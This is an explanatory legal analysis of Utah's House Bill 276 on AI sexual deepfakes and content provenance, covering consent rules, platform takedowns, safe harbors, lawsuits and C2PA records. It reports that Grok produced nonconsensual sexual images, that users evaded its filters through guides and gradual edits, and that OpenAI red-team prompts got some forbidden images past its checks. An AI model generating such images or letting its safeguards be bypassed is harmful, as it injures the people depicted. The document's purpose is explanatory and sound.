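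### What Utah adds

Under Section 13-72b-306, the platform part of Utah's act "does not expand or modify" the federal requirements. This should settle most arguments over small differences in wording. For example, Utah's clause on copies lacks the word "known" and has no deadline of its own, so a plaintiff might argue that Utah platforms must search more widely than federal law requires, or keep searching after the 48 hours. Section 306 gives the platform a strong answer to both arguments. It should also give Utah's courts good reason to follow federal court decisions on what a valid request is.

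| | Take It Down Act | House Bill 276 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal duty begins | 19 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Pictures covered | Real and fake | Fake only |
| Deadline for the reported picture | As soon as possible, and within 48 hours | Within 48 hours |
| Copies | "known identical copies", within 48 hours | "any identical copy", with no separate deadline |
| Who can act against the platform | The FTC | The person depicted, or her heirs |
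| What the platform may have to pay | A civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation | Damages and legal fees to the person who sued |

Utah's law adds a private lawsuit. Under federal law, the person depicted depends on the FTC to choose her case from all the complaints it receives. A platform that expects the FTC to overlook the late removal of one Logan student's image now has to consider that the student may hire a lawyer and sue.

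The federal removal requirements predate Utah's, contrary to Utah Public Radio's report on 29 April 2026 that the state was "once again moving ahead of federal regulators". The station described the reporting channel, the 48-hour limit and the search for identical copies as requirements of the new law, but all three were in a federal statute that the president had signed eleven months earlier. When the story ran, the federal removal duty was 20 days away and Utah's was more than eight months away. The station also said that federal law requires the removal of some deepfakes only "in limited cases", but the federal removal duty is broader than Utah's.

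The station was more accurate when it said that federal law does not broadly address how people create this content. The warning letters to the dozen nudify sites demanded a way for people to request the removal of pictures on the sites, but a site could provide one and keep making new fakes for its customers. From January, Utah's act will also require such a site to get the depicted person's consent before supplying the picture.

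## The consent rule for AI image generators

An AI image generation service can break Utah's law before anyone complains. Section 13-72b-201 bars it from distributing a counterfeit intimate image "without first obtaining consent" from the person shown. The section makes no exception for a company that didn't know the person was real or thought she had agreed. A platform, by contrast, breaks the law only if it "knowingly" allows an image to circulate. Ding and colleagues point out that several US states have made it a crime to create these images but haven't made clear who in the AI supply chain counts as the creator. Utah avoids that uncertainty by putting the duty on the company that runs the service.

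### What counts as consent

The Utah Legislature defined consent as express permission that a person gives freely and "with full knowledge of the nature and purpose of the generation". The service must obtain permission for each specific image before generating it, and the person must be able to revoke that permission at any time. Congress set a less demanding standard in the criminal part of the federal Take It Down Act, where consent means an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" free from force, fraud and coercion. That definition does not mention separate permission for each image. A person who signs an irrevocable release for any images a company wants to make has therefore not consented under Utah's act, even if the release would satisfy federal law.

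The requirement of specific consent is hard to apply to image generators because the same request usually produces a different picture each time. The person can approve a source photograph and a description in advance, but not the exact picture. A court will probably accept consent to a detailed request, since otherwise nobody could give valid consent, but the act does not specify how much detail is enough. The service can't make the picture first and then ask for the person's consent, because the definition requires consent before the picture is made. Section 201 separately requires the consent system to obtain agreement before the image is "distributed", but meeting that later deadline does not satisfy the definition.

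The consent system must also confirm the identity of the person consenting "with reasonable accuracy" and keep a record for at least seven years. The service may not demand more personal information than it reasonably needs for these purposes. The record will link a named person to a request for a sexual picture, so a leak could do serious harm. Companies still have a reason to keep it longer than seven years, because the person depicted has at least ten years to sue.

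The legislature put no number on "reasonable accuracy". A driver's license can show who is giving consent, but the company also needs to confirm that this person is the one in the picture, perhaps by comparing the picture with a live selfie. If such a check wrongly accepted one impostor in 100, 10,000 impersonation attempts would produce 100 false consents. The act also sets no minimum age for consent, though a child's consent would not protect the company, because federal law separately bans sexually explicit images of children.

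A service also has to work out when to ask. If a user uploads a photograph, the company can reasonably assume that it shows a real person. If the user types only a description, the face in the result may resemble someone by chance. A company could compare faces with a database of celebrities, but Fontana and colleagues found that Grok users also targeted private individuals, whom such a database would miss. Including them would require collecting ordinary people's faces on a huge scale. Asking the user whether the person is real is easy, but the user has the most reason to lie. The act requires the person in the picture to be recognizable but doesn't specify to whom. An accidental lookalike probably has no claim, because a digital forgery must be a depiction "of" an identifiable individual, and a picture that merely resembles a stranger is not a depiction of her.

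When an AI image service puts one woman's face on another's body, it may need consent from both women. Utah's definition covers the second woman if a tattoo or another distinguishing feature makes her recognizable. C.A. Goldberg, a victims' rights law firm, asks whether the Take It Down Act protects both women in such a picture.

The act has no rule on pictures that a service delivered before the person depicted revoked her consent. The delivery was lawful at the time, and the act does not require the company to recover copies from customers' phones. Copies in a customer's online account are riskier for the company. The act's definition of "distribute" includes "provide access to", so a service that lets the customer keep opening the picture is arguably distributing it again, this time without consent. Deleting the stored copy immediately is safest. But the act does not require a consent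 system to include a way to revoke consent, and it sets no deadline for acting on a revocation, so a company that took a week could argue that the delay was reasonable.

### The safe harbor

A company that breaks the consent rule can still avoid liability under section 203. Defay told Utah Public Radio that she wanted to "create a safe harbor for those who are good actors in this space". The company has to prove that it qualifies, although under the pleading rules the person suing must first state facts against it. The table lists the conditions in the order they appear in the law and shows which ones the legislature waived for a service that blocks all intimate images.

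| Condition | Service that makes these images with consent | Service that blocks all intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Does not hold itself out as a service for creating counterfeit intimate images | Required | Required |
| Has a written policy with a ban on nonconsensual images, reasonable safeguards and procedures for handling reports | Required | Waived |
| Followed that policy in the case at hand | Required | Waived |
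| Published the policy where the public can easily find it | Required | Required |
| Published a general description of its safeguards | Required | Waived |
| Ran a consent system that meets section 201 | Required | Waived |
| Acted promptly, once notified, to prevent further distribution | Required | Required |
| Did not know before the notice that the image lacked consent | Required | Required |
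| Had its consent system working as designed | Required | Waived |
| Reasonably relied on information from the consent system | Required | Waived |
| Acted promptly, on discovering the violation, to prevent further distribution | Required | Required |

The last four conditions come from a subsection on services that distributed a nonconsensual image despite their precautions. Every valid claim will involve such an image, so a company will probably have to meet all the conditions in its column. It could argue that the last four are an alternative to the first seven, but then a site that openly advertised fake nudes could qualify if it had a working consent system, which would make the first condition pointless.

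Section 205 also requires a generation service to warn users against distributing nonconsensual images, explain how to report a violation, and publish its written policy and a general description of its safeguards. The description can leave out technical details that would help someone get around the safeguards. A service that blocks intimate images must publish the description even though the safe harbor does not require one.

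Nobody has an obvious way to enforce section 205. The right to sue a generation service covers only violations of section 201, and no state agency enforces this half of the bill. A company that publishes nothing mainly risks losing the safe harbor when someone sues it over an image.

### Why most companies will block these images

Blocking is cheaper than obtaining consent because a company that seeks consent still needs filters to stop images of people who have not agreed. For each permitted picture, it must also contact the person, check her identity, store the record and deal with any change of mind. In return it gains some customers, such as adult performers who want pictures of themselves. Most users of a general-purpose generator want other things, so that business is unlikely to cover the cost of the system and the lawsuits that would follow its mistakes. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses,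 Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing. That figure covers far more than Utah, but it suggests how expensive such lawsuits could be.

To use the shortcut, a company needs a written policy and reasonable technical safeguards that "categorically prevent the generation of intimate images". The more sensible reading of "categorically" is that the company blocks intimate images as a category, regardless of who is in them or whether that person consented. A court has good reasons not to read the word as "without exception". That reading would make the shortcut useless, since a company needs it only when its safeguards have failed to block an image. The legislature also asked for "reasonable" safeguards, which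 need not be perfect. And it waived two conditions that matter only after the safeguards have failed to stop a nonconsensual image, which would be pointless if a single failure ended the protection.

The shortcut implies that a company that blocks these images is still a generation service. If a court disagreed, the company would escape the publication duties too, and would not have to prove anything about its safeguards. But each image that gets through would weaken the company's claim to be outside the definition, and a service that had produced thousands could not credibly make that claim.

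It is less clear whether a company can use the shortcut if it blocks nudes of real people but allows nudes of imaginary ones. When X restricted Grok in January 2026, it still let users make revealing pictures of AI-generated or imaginary characters, as The Tatva reported. The federal definition that Utah borrowed concerns pictures of an "identifiable individual", so a nude of an invented person may not legally be an intimate image, even though it is one in ordinary language. On that reading, a company could sell adult pictures of invented people and still use the shortcut, provided its safeguards kept real people out. Proving that would be much harder than proving a ban on all nudity, because the company would have to show that it could tell real faces from invented ones. The issue will matter more as companies add "spicy" and "erotica" modes to their chatbots, a trend Ding and colleagues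 describe.

A service marketed for making explicit deepfakes cannot qualify for the safe harbor by either route, because both restrict how a company presents itself. That restriction covers all counterfeit intimate images, including consensual ones. For example, a site might advertise realistic nudes to adult performers, check their identity and make pictures only of the performer who ordered them. The site would comply with the consent rule, but the safe harbor would not protect it if an impostor got past the identity check.

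The consent rule is harder for an ordinary nudify site to meet, because its customers upload photographs of other people, few of whom would agree. Unlike Minnesota, Utah has not banned such sites outright, but one that really asked for consent would lose most of its business. A site that toned down its advertising would still need either a proper consent system or a block on the images it sells.

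### What the main generators allow in late 2026

Leading companies already prohibit sexual images of real people. Grok's developer, which now publishes its policies as SpaceXSI (2026), bars users from "undressing or nudifying real persons" and from otherwise altering a real person's likeness to show them in an intimate or sexual context. The current version of its rules, which took effect on 14 August, states no exception for people who agree. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes sexual deepfakes of real people as a violation of the company's usage policies. Google's policy restricts its Gemini chatbot from producing sexually explicit images, according to the technology site Techweez (2026). Anthropic's Claude doesn't generate images.

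SpaceXSI's policy sets a rule for users but does not describe Grok's safeguards, so the policy alone would not satisfy Utah's publication duties. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) sets out the company's reporting procedure. People can report an image without an account, and the company undertakes to remove a violating image within 48 hours of a valid request and to tell the person who reported it the outcome. OpenAI's system card is closer to the general description that Utah requires, because it describes separate checks on the request, any picture the user uploads, and the finished image before the user sees it.

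OpenAI tested these checks with prompts it designed to produce forbidden images. In the sexual category, 0.52 percent of the prompts got a forbidden image past the checks in one version of Images 2.5 and 1.04 percent did in the other, compared with 2.07 percent in the older Images 2.0. At the lowest of these rates, a million similar prompts would produce 5,200 forbidden images.

The test was small, though. The percentages fit a set of 193 sexual prompts, which would mean the three systems let through one, two and four images. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between them. The figures also don't isolate explicit deepfakes, because the sexual category is not limited to real people. OpenAI put "compromising depictions of real people" in a category with religious satire and other subjects, where between 1.5 and 2.1 percent of prompts succeeded. The company has since published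 a system card for Images 2.6, included in its *Deployment safety* listing, so the safeguards tested here are no longer its newest.

Independent evidence on Grok is much worse for the company. Fontana and colleagues found abuse in 3 percent of everything users got Grok's public account to draw or edit, whereas OpenAI's percentages are shares of deliberate attacks. Many of the abusive pictures fall outside Utah's definition because users often asked for revealing clothes. But 42.2 percent of the abusive conversations, roughly 630 or 1.3 percent of the whole sample, involved removing clothing or increasing nudity, although some of those pictures may have left the person partly covered.

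In June, after the study, WIRED still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official on Grok's website, according to Clubic. Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's companies on 23 November, arguing that the companies had disregarded safety when they built and released Grok, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026).

ChatGPT and Grok both refused to remove a woman's dress in a test that the Guardian published on 1 October. The woman in the picture was AI-generated, so the test harmed nobody, and it was too small to give a refusal rate. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) reports that after refusing, Grok offered a "less explicit version", which might leave the woman in underwear. Utah's consent rule would usually not cover a picture of someone in underwear or a bikini.

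These results give a court some basis for deciding what counts as "reasonable safeguards." The act doesn't define that phrase or set a maximum failure rate, but it requires the judge to consider whether a company's safeguards are consistent with widely accepted industry standards and whether the company updates them regularly. The judge must also consider whether the safeguards include technical measures to detect and prevent these images, and reasonable measures against users who try to get around the safeguards.

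The industry has no single standard. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark covering many kinds of harmful content, found robust safety mechanisms in leading commercial models but no sign of working filters in any of the open-source models it tested. A website that runs an open-source model for its customers can be a generation service, and its owner might argue that such models normally have no filter. That argument should fail, because the act separately directs the court to look for technical measures. The site is better compared with other companies that sell image generation to the public, and it would look careless next to OpenAI if it checked only the wording of requests.

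A company may find it harder to prove that it updates its safeguards regularly than to prove that it has a filter. Clubic reported in June that guides to evading Grok's restrictions were circulating publicly, and a company that didn't fix publicly known weaknesses would struggle to show that its safeguards were up to date. Fontana and colleagues recommend safeguards that check the whole conversation, because users often sexualize a picture through a series of small edits.

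Stricter filters will also block harmless pictures. When Fontana and colleagues used an AI model to find abusive conversations, it flagged 2,643, but they estimated the number at about 1,500 after human annotation. A generator that relied on a similar model would refuse many legitimate edits. Utah's act doesn't let users sue over a wrongly refused picture, so a company worried about lawsuits has good reason to accept those errors.

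## How a person depicted can sue, and what can stop the suit

A person shown in an explicit deepfake can sue the generation service that supplied it without their consent, or a platform that failed to remove it after a valid report. The same remedies are available against both, but a plaintiff who loses is more likely to owe legal fees to a platform than to a generation service.

Anyone "injured by a violation" can sue, or their heirs can if they have died. A court will probably limit the claim to the person depicted, because the act treats a generator's violation as an invasion of that person's own privacy and its pleading rules refer to an image "depicting the plaintiff". Without those provisions, the wording might also cover a husband distressed by a fake nude of his wife. Heirs can sue over an injury the depicted person suffered while alive, but it is less clear whether they can sue over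 a fake made after the person's death.

### What a court can award

If the plaintiff proves a violation, the judge must order the company to stop and to remove or destroy the image and all copies "within the defendant's possession or control". The order doesn't cover copies on a stranger's phone or another website. The plaintiff is also entitled to reasonable attorney fees and any actual damages, including for emotional distress. A plaintiff can win without proving any loss, but may then receive only the court orders and attorney fees.

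The act sets no fixed sum per image, because the legislature deleted one from the bill, so a court must put a value on the plaintiff's distress. Senate Bill 310, another 2026 Utah bill on intimate images, provides for up to $10,000 per defendant when that exceeds the proven harm, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk (2026). House Bill 276 counts each unlawful distribution by a generator, and each ignored notice to a platform, as a separate violation. Because there is no fixed sum to multiply, the number of violations matters mainly as evidence of how badly the company behaved.

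A court can add punitive damages if the violation was willful, reckless or malicious. The Utah Code's *Punitive Damages* sets stricter general rules, requiring clear and convincing evidence and an award of compensatory or general damages first. Those rules apply "except as otherwise provided by statute", so a plaintiff can argue that House Bill 276 overrides them. That argument is reasonable for the kind of conduct that qualifies, because the act has its own list, but weaker for the standard of proof, which the act doesn't mention.

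The general rules also give the state half of any punitive damages above $50,000, and that provision has no exception for other statutes. If a court awarded $250,000 in punitive damages, the plaintiff would get $150,000 (the first $50,000 plus half of the rest), and the other $100,000 would go to a state fund for victims' services.

### The time limit

The plaintiff can sue until three years after she discovered, or reasonably should have discovered, the violation, or until ten years after the violation, whichever is later. The table applies this rule to a generator that supplies a fake on 1 March 2027.

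| She discovers it on | Three years from discovery | Ten years from the violation | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2027 | 1 June 2030 | 1 March 2037 | 1 March 2037 |
| 1 June 2033 | 1 June 2036 | 1 March 2037 | 1 March 2037 |
| 1 June 2035 | 1 June 2038 | 1 March 2037 | 1 June 2038 |

A person depicted can sue until ten years after the violation or three years after she discovered, or could have discovered, the picture, whichever is later. There is no final cut-off, so someone who could not have found the picture before 2050 could sue until 2053. The long deadline helps people whose fakes circulate in private groups and people who were children when a classmate made the picture.

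The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has no clause applying it to earlier conduct, so a generator that supplied a fake in December 2026 should face no claim. A platform can still be liable for hosting that picture, because it violates the act by ignoring a notice. If the person depicted reports the picture in February 2027 and the platform does nothing, the violation occurs in February.

### A platform that ignores a report

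The student in Logan reported a fake nude of herself to the social network at 8:15 p.m. on Friday, 8 January 2027. If the network had never responded, it would have broken the rule when the 48 hours ran out on Sunday evening, and she could sue until at least 10 January 2037.

A defendant normally has to raise its own defenses, but under Utah's heightened pleading standard, the student's complaint must state specific facts showing that the platform does not qualify for its safe harbor. Under section 305, she can do this by giving the date, method and content of her notice, the platform's response or silence, and the facts showing that it missed the deadline. She should have all of this if she kept a copy of the form and took a screenshot of the post on Monday. A complaint that only accused the platform of ignoring victims would fail, because the act rejects "general or conclusory allegations".

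To qualify for the safe harbor, a platform must respond to notices in good faith and have removal procedures that comply with the act. When assessing good faith, the judge must consider the platform's size and resources, how much content it carries, how effective its proactive measures are, and whether those measures match widely accepted industry standards. A small forum can therefore cite its lack of staff, and a huge network can cite its volume of posts, though the network's resources count against it.

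If the network proves that it usually removes images within a day and that a software fault lost the student's request, it would have a good argument that it acted in good faith, but it is unclear whether that is enough. Section 304 first lists the procedures and good faith, then states that a platform qualifies "even if" a nonconsensual image appeared there, provided that it didn't know of the image beforehand and complied after receiving notice. If a platform must meet all these conditions, the safe harbor protects only platforms that removed the image on time, which haven't broken the rule anyway. A court therefore has a good reason to hold that proper procedures and good faith are enough, which would excuse some honest failures to meet the 48-hour deadline. The student could reply that a platform whose software loses requests has not really "implemented and maintained" a compliant procedure.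 That reply would be stronger if the platform had lost many requests.

The platform can raise the safe harbor in a motion to dismiss, before it answers the complaint. Courts usually take the plaintiff's facts as true at that stage, so a platform that relies on its own account of a software fault will probably have to wait for summary judgment, when a judge can decide the case on the evidence without a trial. If the platform wins on the safe harbor at either stage, the judge must order the student to pay its reasonable legal fees. For example, if those fees covered 100 hours of work at $400 an hour, she would owe $40,000, even though the platform left the picture up past the deadline.

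If the network had ignored her, the student would have a strong case for the court orders, damages for distress and her own fees. Evidence that it had ignored hundreds of similar reports would also support punitive damages.

### A generator whose safeguards are hidden

Suppose a teacher in Provo learns in May 2027 that a neighbor used an online image generator to turn her staff photograph into a realistic nude. The neighbor admits it and names the service, so she does not have to work out which tool made the picture. Nobody asked for her consent, so the company has broken the consent rule, but the company says on its website that it blocks all intimate images. The generators' safe harbor protects the company if its safeguards were reasonable and it meets the remaining conditions. The best evidence of whether the safeguards were reasonable is in the company's test results and engineering records,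 which the teacher cannot see.

The company can move to dismiss before filing an answer, which helps it keep those records private. The Utah Judiciary's *Initial Disclosures* explains that a defendant's automatic disclosures are due within 42 days after the first answer is filed, so the clock does not start until then. Even after an answer is filed, the company has to volunteer only the material that supports its own case, and the teacher has to ask for the rest through discovery, the formal exchange of evidence.

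The teacher may be able to ask earlier. According to the Utah Judiciary's *Discovery deadlines*, a party who has met her own disclosure obligations may seek discovery from any source, and can send written questions with her disclosures. The teacher could therefore disclose her evidence early and request the test results at once. The company would probably ask the judge to block the request until the court had ruled on its motion. The judge might well agree, since the legislature evidently wanted to let companies end weak cases before paying for discovery.

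For now, her complaint must rely on what she can see. Section 204 lists five kinds of facts and requires a plaintiff to show "one or more" of them. The easiest for her to show is that the service distributed a fake image of her "without requesting or obtaining" her consent. The section also requires her to show that the service falls outside the safe harbor. The company will reply that the lack of consent doesn't show this, because a service that blocks intimate images doesn't need a consent system.

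The text supports both readings. If the teacher is right, almost every real victim can satisfy the standard, which then does little more than require details. If the company is right, victims can't use the item on consent against the many generators that will choose to block these images, and they have to describe safeguards that only the company can examine. The teacher's reading seems slightly better because of the words "one or more", but her lawyer would be unwise to rely on it alone.

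Some useful evidence is public. The teacher can check whether the company has published its policy. Even a service that blocks these images must do so to qualify for the safe harbor. She can save advertisements that promote fake nudes, guides to evading the filter, and independent tests of the service. She can also report the picture to the company and record what happens. If the neighbor can still open it in his account three weeks later, she can state that the company knew about the image and failed to act promptly, which is also on the list.

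If the judge finds the complaint too vague, the act requires dismissal "without prejudice", which means the person depicted can try again. If the amended complaint has the same defect, the judge must dismiss the case permanently and make that person pay the company's costs of bringing the second motion.

**Discovery limits.** A plaintiff who gets past these motions may still have trouble examining the company's safeguards, because Utah ties the normal amount of discovery to the damages she claims. According to the Utah Judiciary's *Disclosure and Discovery*, a claim for $50,000 or less allows three hours of depositions (questioning under oath), five document requests and no written questions. A claim for $300,000 or more allows 30 hours, 20 requests and 20 questions. A plaintiff who chooses a lower tier cannot recover more than its limit unless she amends her claim. Because the act sets no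 fixed damages, the teacher must estimate the value of her distress before she sees the company's records. A low estimate would leave her few ways to investigate a complicated filter, though a judge can allow more discovery if she shows it is necessary and proportionate.

### Who pays the lawyers

In American lawsuits, each side usually pays its own lawyers. House Bill 276 makes several exceptions, and the most important one applies only to platforms.

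| Outcome | Suit against a platform | Suit against a generation service |
|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff wins | The platform pays her fees | The service pays her fees |
| The judge dismisses her first complaint as too vague | Each side pays its own | Each side pays its own |
| The judge dismisses her amended complaint as too vague | She pays for the second motion | She pays for the second motion |
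| The company establishes its safe harbor before trial | She pays the platform's fees | Each side pays its own |
| The company establishes its safe harbor at trial | Each side pays its own | Each side pays its own |

A person suing a platform knows whether she sent a valid report, and the legislature may have thought this lets her judge her chances better than a person suing a generator can. She doesn't know how the platform handled the report internally, however, and that could determine whether the platform acted in good faith. Plaintiffs suing generators have even less access to the evidence, so the more generous rule for them makes sense.

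Supporters told a Senate committee on 26 February 2026 that the safe harbors and pleading standards would limit frivolous lawsuits, according to an AI-written summary of the hearing, Citizen Portal's *Committee advances AI bill to ban nonconsensual intimate deepfakes, require provenance metadata* (2026). The platform fee rule also affects lawsuits that aren't frivolous. Even if a plaintiff validly reported a deepfake and the platform missed the deadline, the plaintiff can owe fees if the platform proves that it failed in good faith. That risk will probably deter people with modest claims more than good-faith arguments from deepfake sites will, since a site that deliberately ignores reports has little basis for such an argument.

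### The pleading rule in federal court

Utah's pleading standard may not apply in federal court. A plaintiff can usually bring a state-law claim there if she and the company are citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. The Provo teacher could sue a California company there if she claimed enough in damages for her distress.

In *Berk v. Choy*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Delaware law that required patients suing for malpractice to file a medical professional's sworn statement with the complaint. The Court held in January 2026 that this law does not apply in federal court. Rule 8 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires only "a short and plain statement of the claim", and the Court held that it "sets a ceiling" on what plaintiffs must provide about the merits at the outset. Utah's attorney general had joined other states in supporting the losing side.

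Utah requires a more detailed complaint, whereas Delaware required a separate document. A company is unlikely to win by relying on that difference, because the Court relied on its earlier decisions refusing to let judges demand extra detail for particular kinds of claims. Utah's rule for generators is especially vulnerable, since it asks for "dates, communications, and other evidence", and Rule 8 does not require evidence in a complaint. In *An Erie Development in Professional Liability Litigation*, the law firm FBT Gibbons expects the decision to prompt more challenges to other state requirements.

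The teacher would still have to state a plausible claim, and the company could still prove its safe harbor later. The rule that makes a losing plaintiff pay a platform's fees may also apply in federal court. In *Berk*, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished a 1949 case about a state law that made unsuccessful shareholders pay the defendant's expenses. That law created a liability that the federal rule at issue did not address. A company sued in Utah's courts can often move the case to federal court, but it may now have a reason to stay in state court.

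### Knowledge without a report

The act is inconsistent about whether a platform can be liable before anyone sends it a formal notice. Under section 301, a platform "knowingly allows" distribution if it receives notice and then fails to follow the takedown rules. Section 305, however, requires a plaintiff who "did not provide notice" to state facts showing that the platform had actual knowledge of the image and failed to take reasonable steps to remove it within 48 hours. Section 305 is itself muddled, because it requires a plaintiff who never sent a notice to show that the platform knew "before the plaintiff provided notice".

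A court will probably require notice. The plaintiff's best argument against this is that section 301 uses the word "if" and not "only if", which leaves room for other proof of knowledge. The safe harbor supports this reading, because it requires that the platform had no actual knowledge before the notice. But section 305 governs the content of complaints and creates no duty of its own. The act also counts violations as failures to comply "after receiving notice", and section 306 prevents the platform rules from expanding the federal requirements, under which the 48 hours begin with a request.

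Most plaintiffs can avoid the dispute by reporting the image and waiting 48 hours, but someone who learns of the image only after it is gone can't do that. If a moderator identified a fake in January, left it up and deleted it in July, the person depicted could lose her only claim against the platform because she hadn't known about the image in time to report it.

### The missing state enforcer

House Bill 276 adds chapter 72c, the provenance act, to the list of laws that the Division of Consumer Protection enforces, in section 13-2-1 of the Utah Code, but it does not add chapter 72b, the deepfake act. The Utah Code's *Enforcement powers* (2025) allows the division to issue citations, order companies to stop and impose fines under the chapters on that list. From 2028, the division will therefore be able to fine a camera maker for failing to attach the required data to photographs, but House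 Bill 276 gives it no power to fine a nudify site for breaking the consent rule.

The omission also leaves room for a company to argue that generative AI, not the company, committed the violation. The Utah Code's *Liability for violation of consumer protection law* (2026) bars that defense only under statutes the division enforces through section 13-2-1, so a company that runs an image generator could try it if sued under the deepfake act. The defense should fail anyway, because the consent rule applies to the company that distributes the picture, whatever software made it.

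The state may also be able to act under the Utah Consumer Sales Practices Act, which prohibits deceptive and unconscionable conduct toward consumers. The division enforces that law too, and has already used it over nonconsensual sexual material. The Utah Attorney General announced a proposed settlement in which Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, would pay $5 million and set up a program to prevent and remove such material and child sexual abuse material. According to the legal site Regulatory Oversight, the division and the FTC had alleged that Aylo broke consumer law by distributing this material and failing to police it. The settlement does not establish that a court would have accepted that argument.

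Most social networks are free, so companies can argue that their users are not consumers in the relevant sense. A Utah judge rejected a similar argument from TikTok. KSL's *Judge rejects TikTok's request to dismiss Utah lawsuit* quotes the judge as "not convinced" that the legislature meant to exclude transactions that involve no money. The division has also shown that it will take on large companies. TechBuzz News (2026) describes a campaign since 2023 that includes two lawsuits against TikTok, one against Snap and a settlement with Meta.

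A platform that promises to remove these images and then ignores reports may have violated consumer law by deceiving its users. A nudify site that gives customers what it advertises has not deceived them, and the woman in the picture may never have dealt with the site. Against such a site, the state would have to argue that selling the images was unconscionable, and the company might raise Section 230 as a defense.

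Utah's attorney general has also tried to persuade companies to act. The Utah Attorney General's *AG Brown Fights Deepfakes* describes letters from a coalition of states urging search engines to restrict searches for terms such as "undress apps", and payment companies to cut off sellers connected with deepfake tools. Losing payment services could hurt a nudify site more than a single lawsuit, but the letters were only requests. If the companies decline and the division chooses other priorities, the person depicted still has to bring her own case under House Bill 276.

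## The rules on recording where an image came from

The Division of Consumer Protection enforces the other half of House Bill 276, the Digital Content Provenance Standards Act. This act is meant to let people check how a file was made, and doesn't ban or remove anything. Margaret Woolley Bussey, who heads Utah's Department of Commerce, told Utah Public Radio that people can see that many deepfakes are unrealistic, and that the provenance rules are for cases where they can't tell.

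### What companies have to do

From 1 January 2027, a large online platform must detect provenance data in the content it distributes, tell users that the data exists, and let them inspect it. The platform can show the data on its own pages, offer it as a download, or link to another site that displays it. It also may not knowingly strip the data from files where keeping it is technically feasible. These duties cover only data that follows the "widely adopted specifications" of an established standards body. The act does not require platforms to label AI pictures, or to look for signs of AI in files without provenance data.

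A platform counts as large if it had more than two million unique monthly users in the past 12 months, but the Utah Legislature defined a "user" as a Utah resident. The state has about 3.5 million residents, so a platform would need to reach more than half of them. YouTube and Google's search engine probably do, but X may not. The division could argue that the legislature meant a worldwide count, since the rest of the definition closely follows a California law, but courts usually apply the definition written in the act. The threshold for AI developers is one million monthly "visitors or users". The act doesn't define "visitors", so that count could include people anywhere.

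AI developers above the threshold must put a "latent" (hidden) disclosure in the images, video and audio that their systems create or substantially modify. A visible "made with AI" stamp is not enough. The disclosure must give the time and date, where feasible and reasonable, and either a digital signature that can prove whether generative AI made or substantially altered the content, or "the name of the capture device manufacturer". The second option makes no sense for a picture that no camera took. The legislature probably copied the phrase from the section on cameras and meant the name of the AI company.

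Read literally, that wording would let a company turn an iPhone photograph into a fake and label it "Apple" without mentioning AI, which would make the fake look more genuine. The act also requires the disclosure to be consistent with industry standards, and under the main standard, AI generators record that a trained model made the picture. A company that follows that standard can't use the loophole, but one that relies on a different standard might try.

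Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders have a similar duty for devices they produce for sale in Utah from 1 January 2028. Each recording must carry the time and date, and either the maker's name or a digital signature. Most digital cameras already write the maker's name and the time into each file in a format called EXIF. Anyone can change those entries with free software, but because the act allows a name in place of a signature, a manufacturer could argue that EXIF is enough. Manufacturers may let users switch the disclosure off, but they don't have to.

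Utah's chief information officer must write separate rules for state web pages where people obtain services or complete transactions, if the officer finds a substantial risk that fraudulent or misleading media could harm residents. The rules must require a record of the software used, the date of creation, and an identifier for the content and any earlier versions. They won't cover content created before 2027.

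### How Content Credentials work

The act names no technical standard. The obvious candidate is Content Credentials, which the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes. Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon take part in the coalition. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to support the standard, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

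Suppose an AI generator makes a picture of a flooded street. As C2PA (2025) and its implementation guidance explain, the process then runs as follows:

1. The generator writes a list of statements about the picture. One must describe an action, such as "created", and for an AI picture the list also gives the source as "trainedAlgorithmicMedia".
2. It computes a hash of the file, leaving out the part that will hold the record, and adds the hash to the list. C2PA recommends SHA-256, the same method that platforms can use to find exact copies of a reported image.
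3. It signs the record with a secret key that belongs to the company. A certificate identifies the company, much as one identifies a secure website. The signed record, called a manifest, usually goes inside the file.
4. When someone opens the file in a program that reads Content Credentials, the program computes the hash again and compares it with the recorded one. It also checks the signature, and whether the certificate comes from an issuer on C2PA's trust list.

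If someone brightens the picture in an ordinary editor, the hashes no longer match and the check fails. An editor that supports the standard avoids this by adding a second signed record, which lists the original picture as the "parent" of the new version. A screenshot is a new file with no record, so the program has nothing to check.

Because people can remove these records, a missing one proves very little. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that people could deter removal only by treating a missing record as suspicious, which would require real photographs to carry records too. This is the best argument for including camera makers in Utah's law, although billions of older photographs will never have a record.

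A valid record shows that a trusted signer made certain statements about the file and that nobody has since changed the protected parts. It doesn't prove that the picture is truthful. For example, a photograph of a screen showing an AI picture could carry a valid camera signature.

Even that limited assurance has weaknesses. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker could replace a record's timestamp without detection and that approved checking programs sometimes gave different results for the same file. A photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later Adobe's checker still reported the signature as valid. Golaszewski and colleagues also changed the recorded location of a Google Pixel photograph, which was possible because the phone's hash didn't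 cover that part of the file. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, though the file had not changed. C2PA says a trusted timestamp can keep a record valid after the certificate expires, but someone has to add it before then.

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on the standard for journalism or legal evidence yet. Their criticisms concern forged or unreliable records, but someone who wants to hide a picture's AI origin can usually delete the record, which is easier than forging one.

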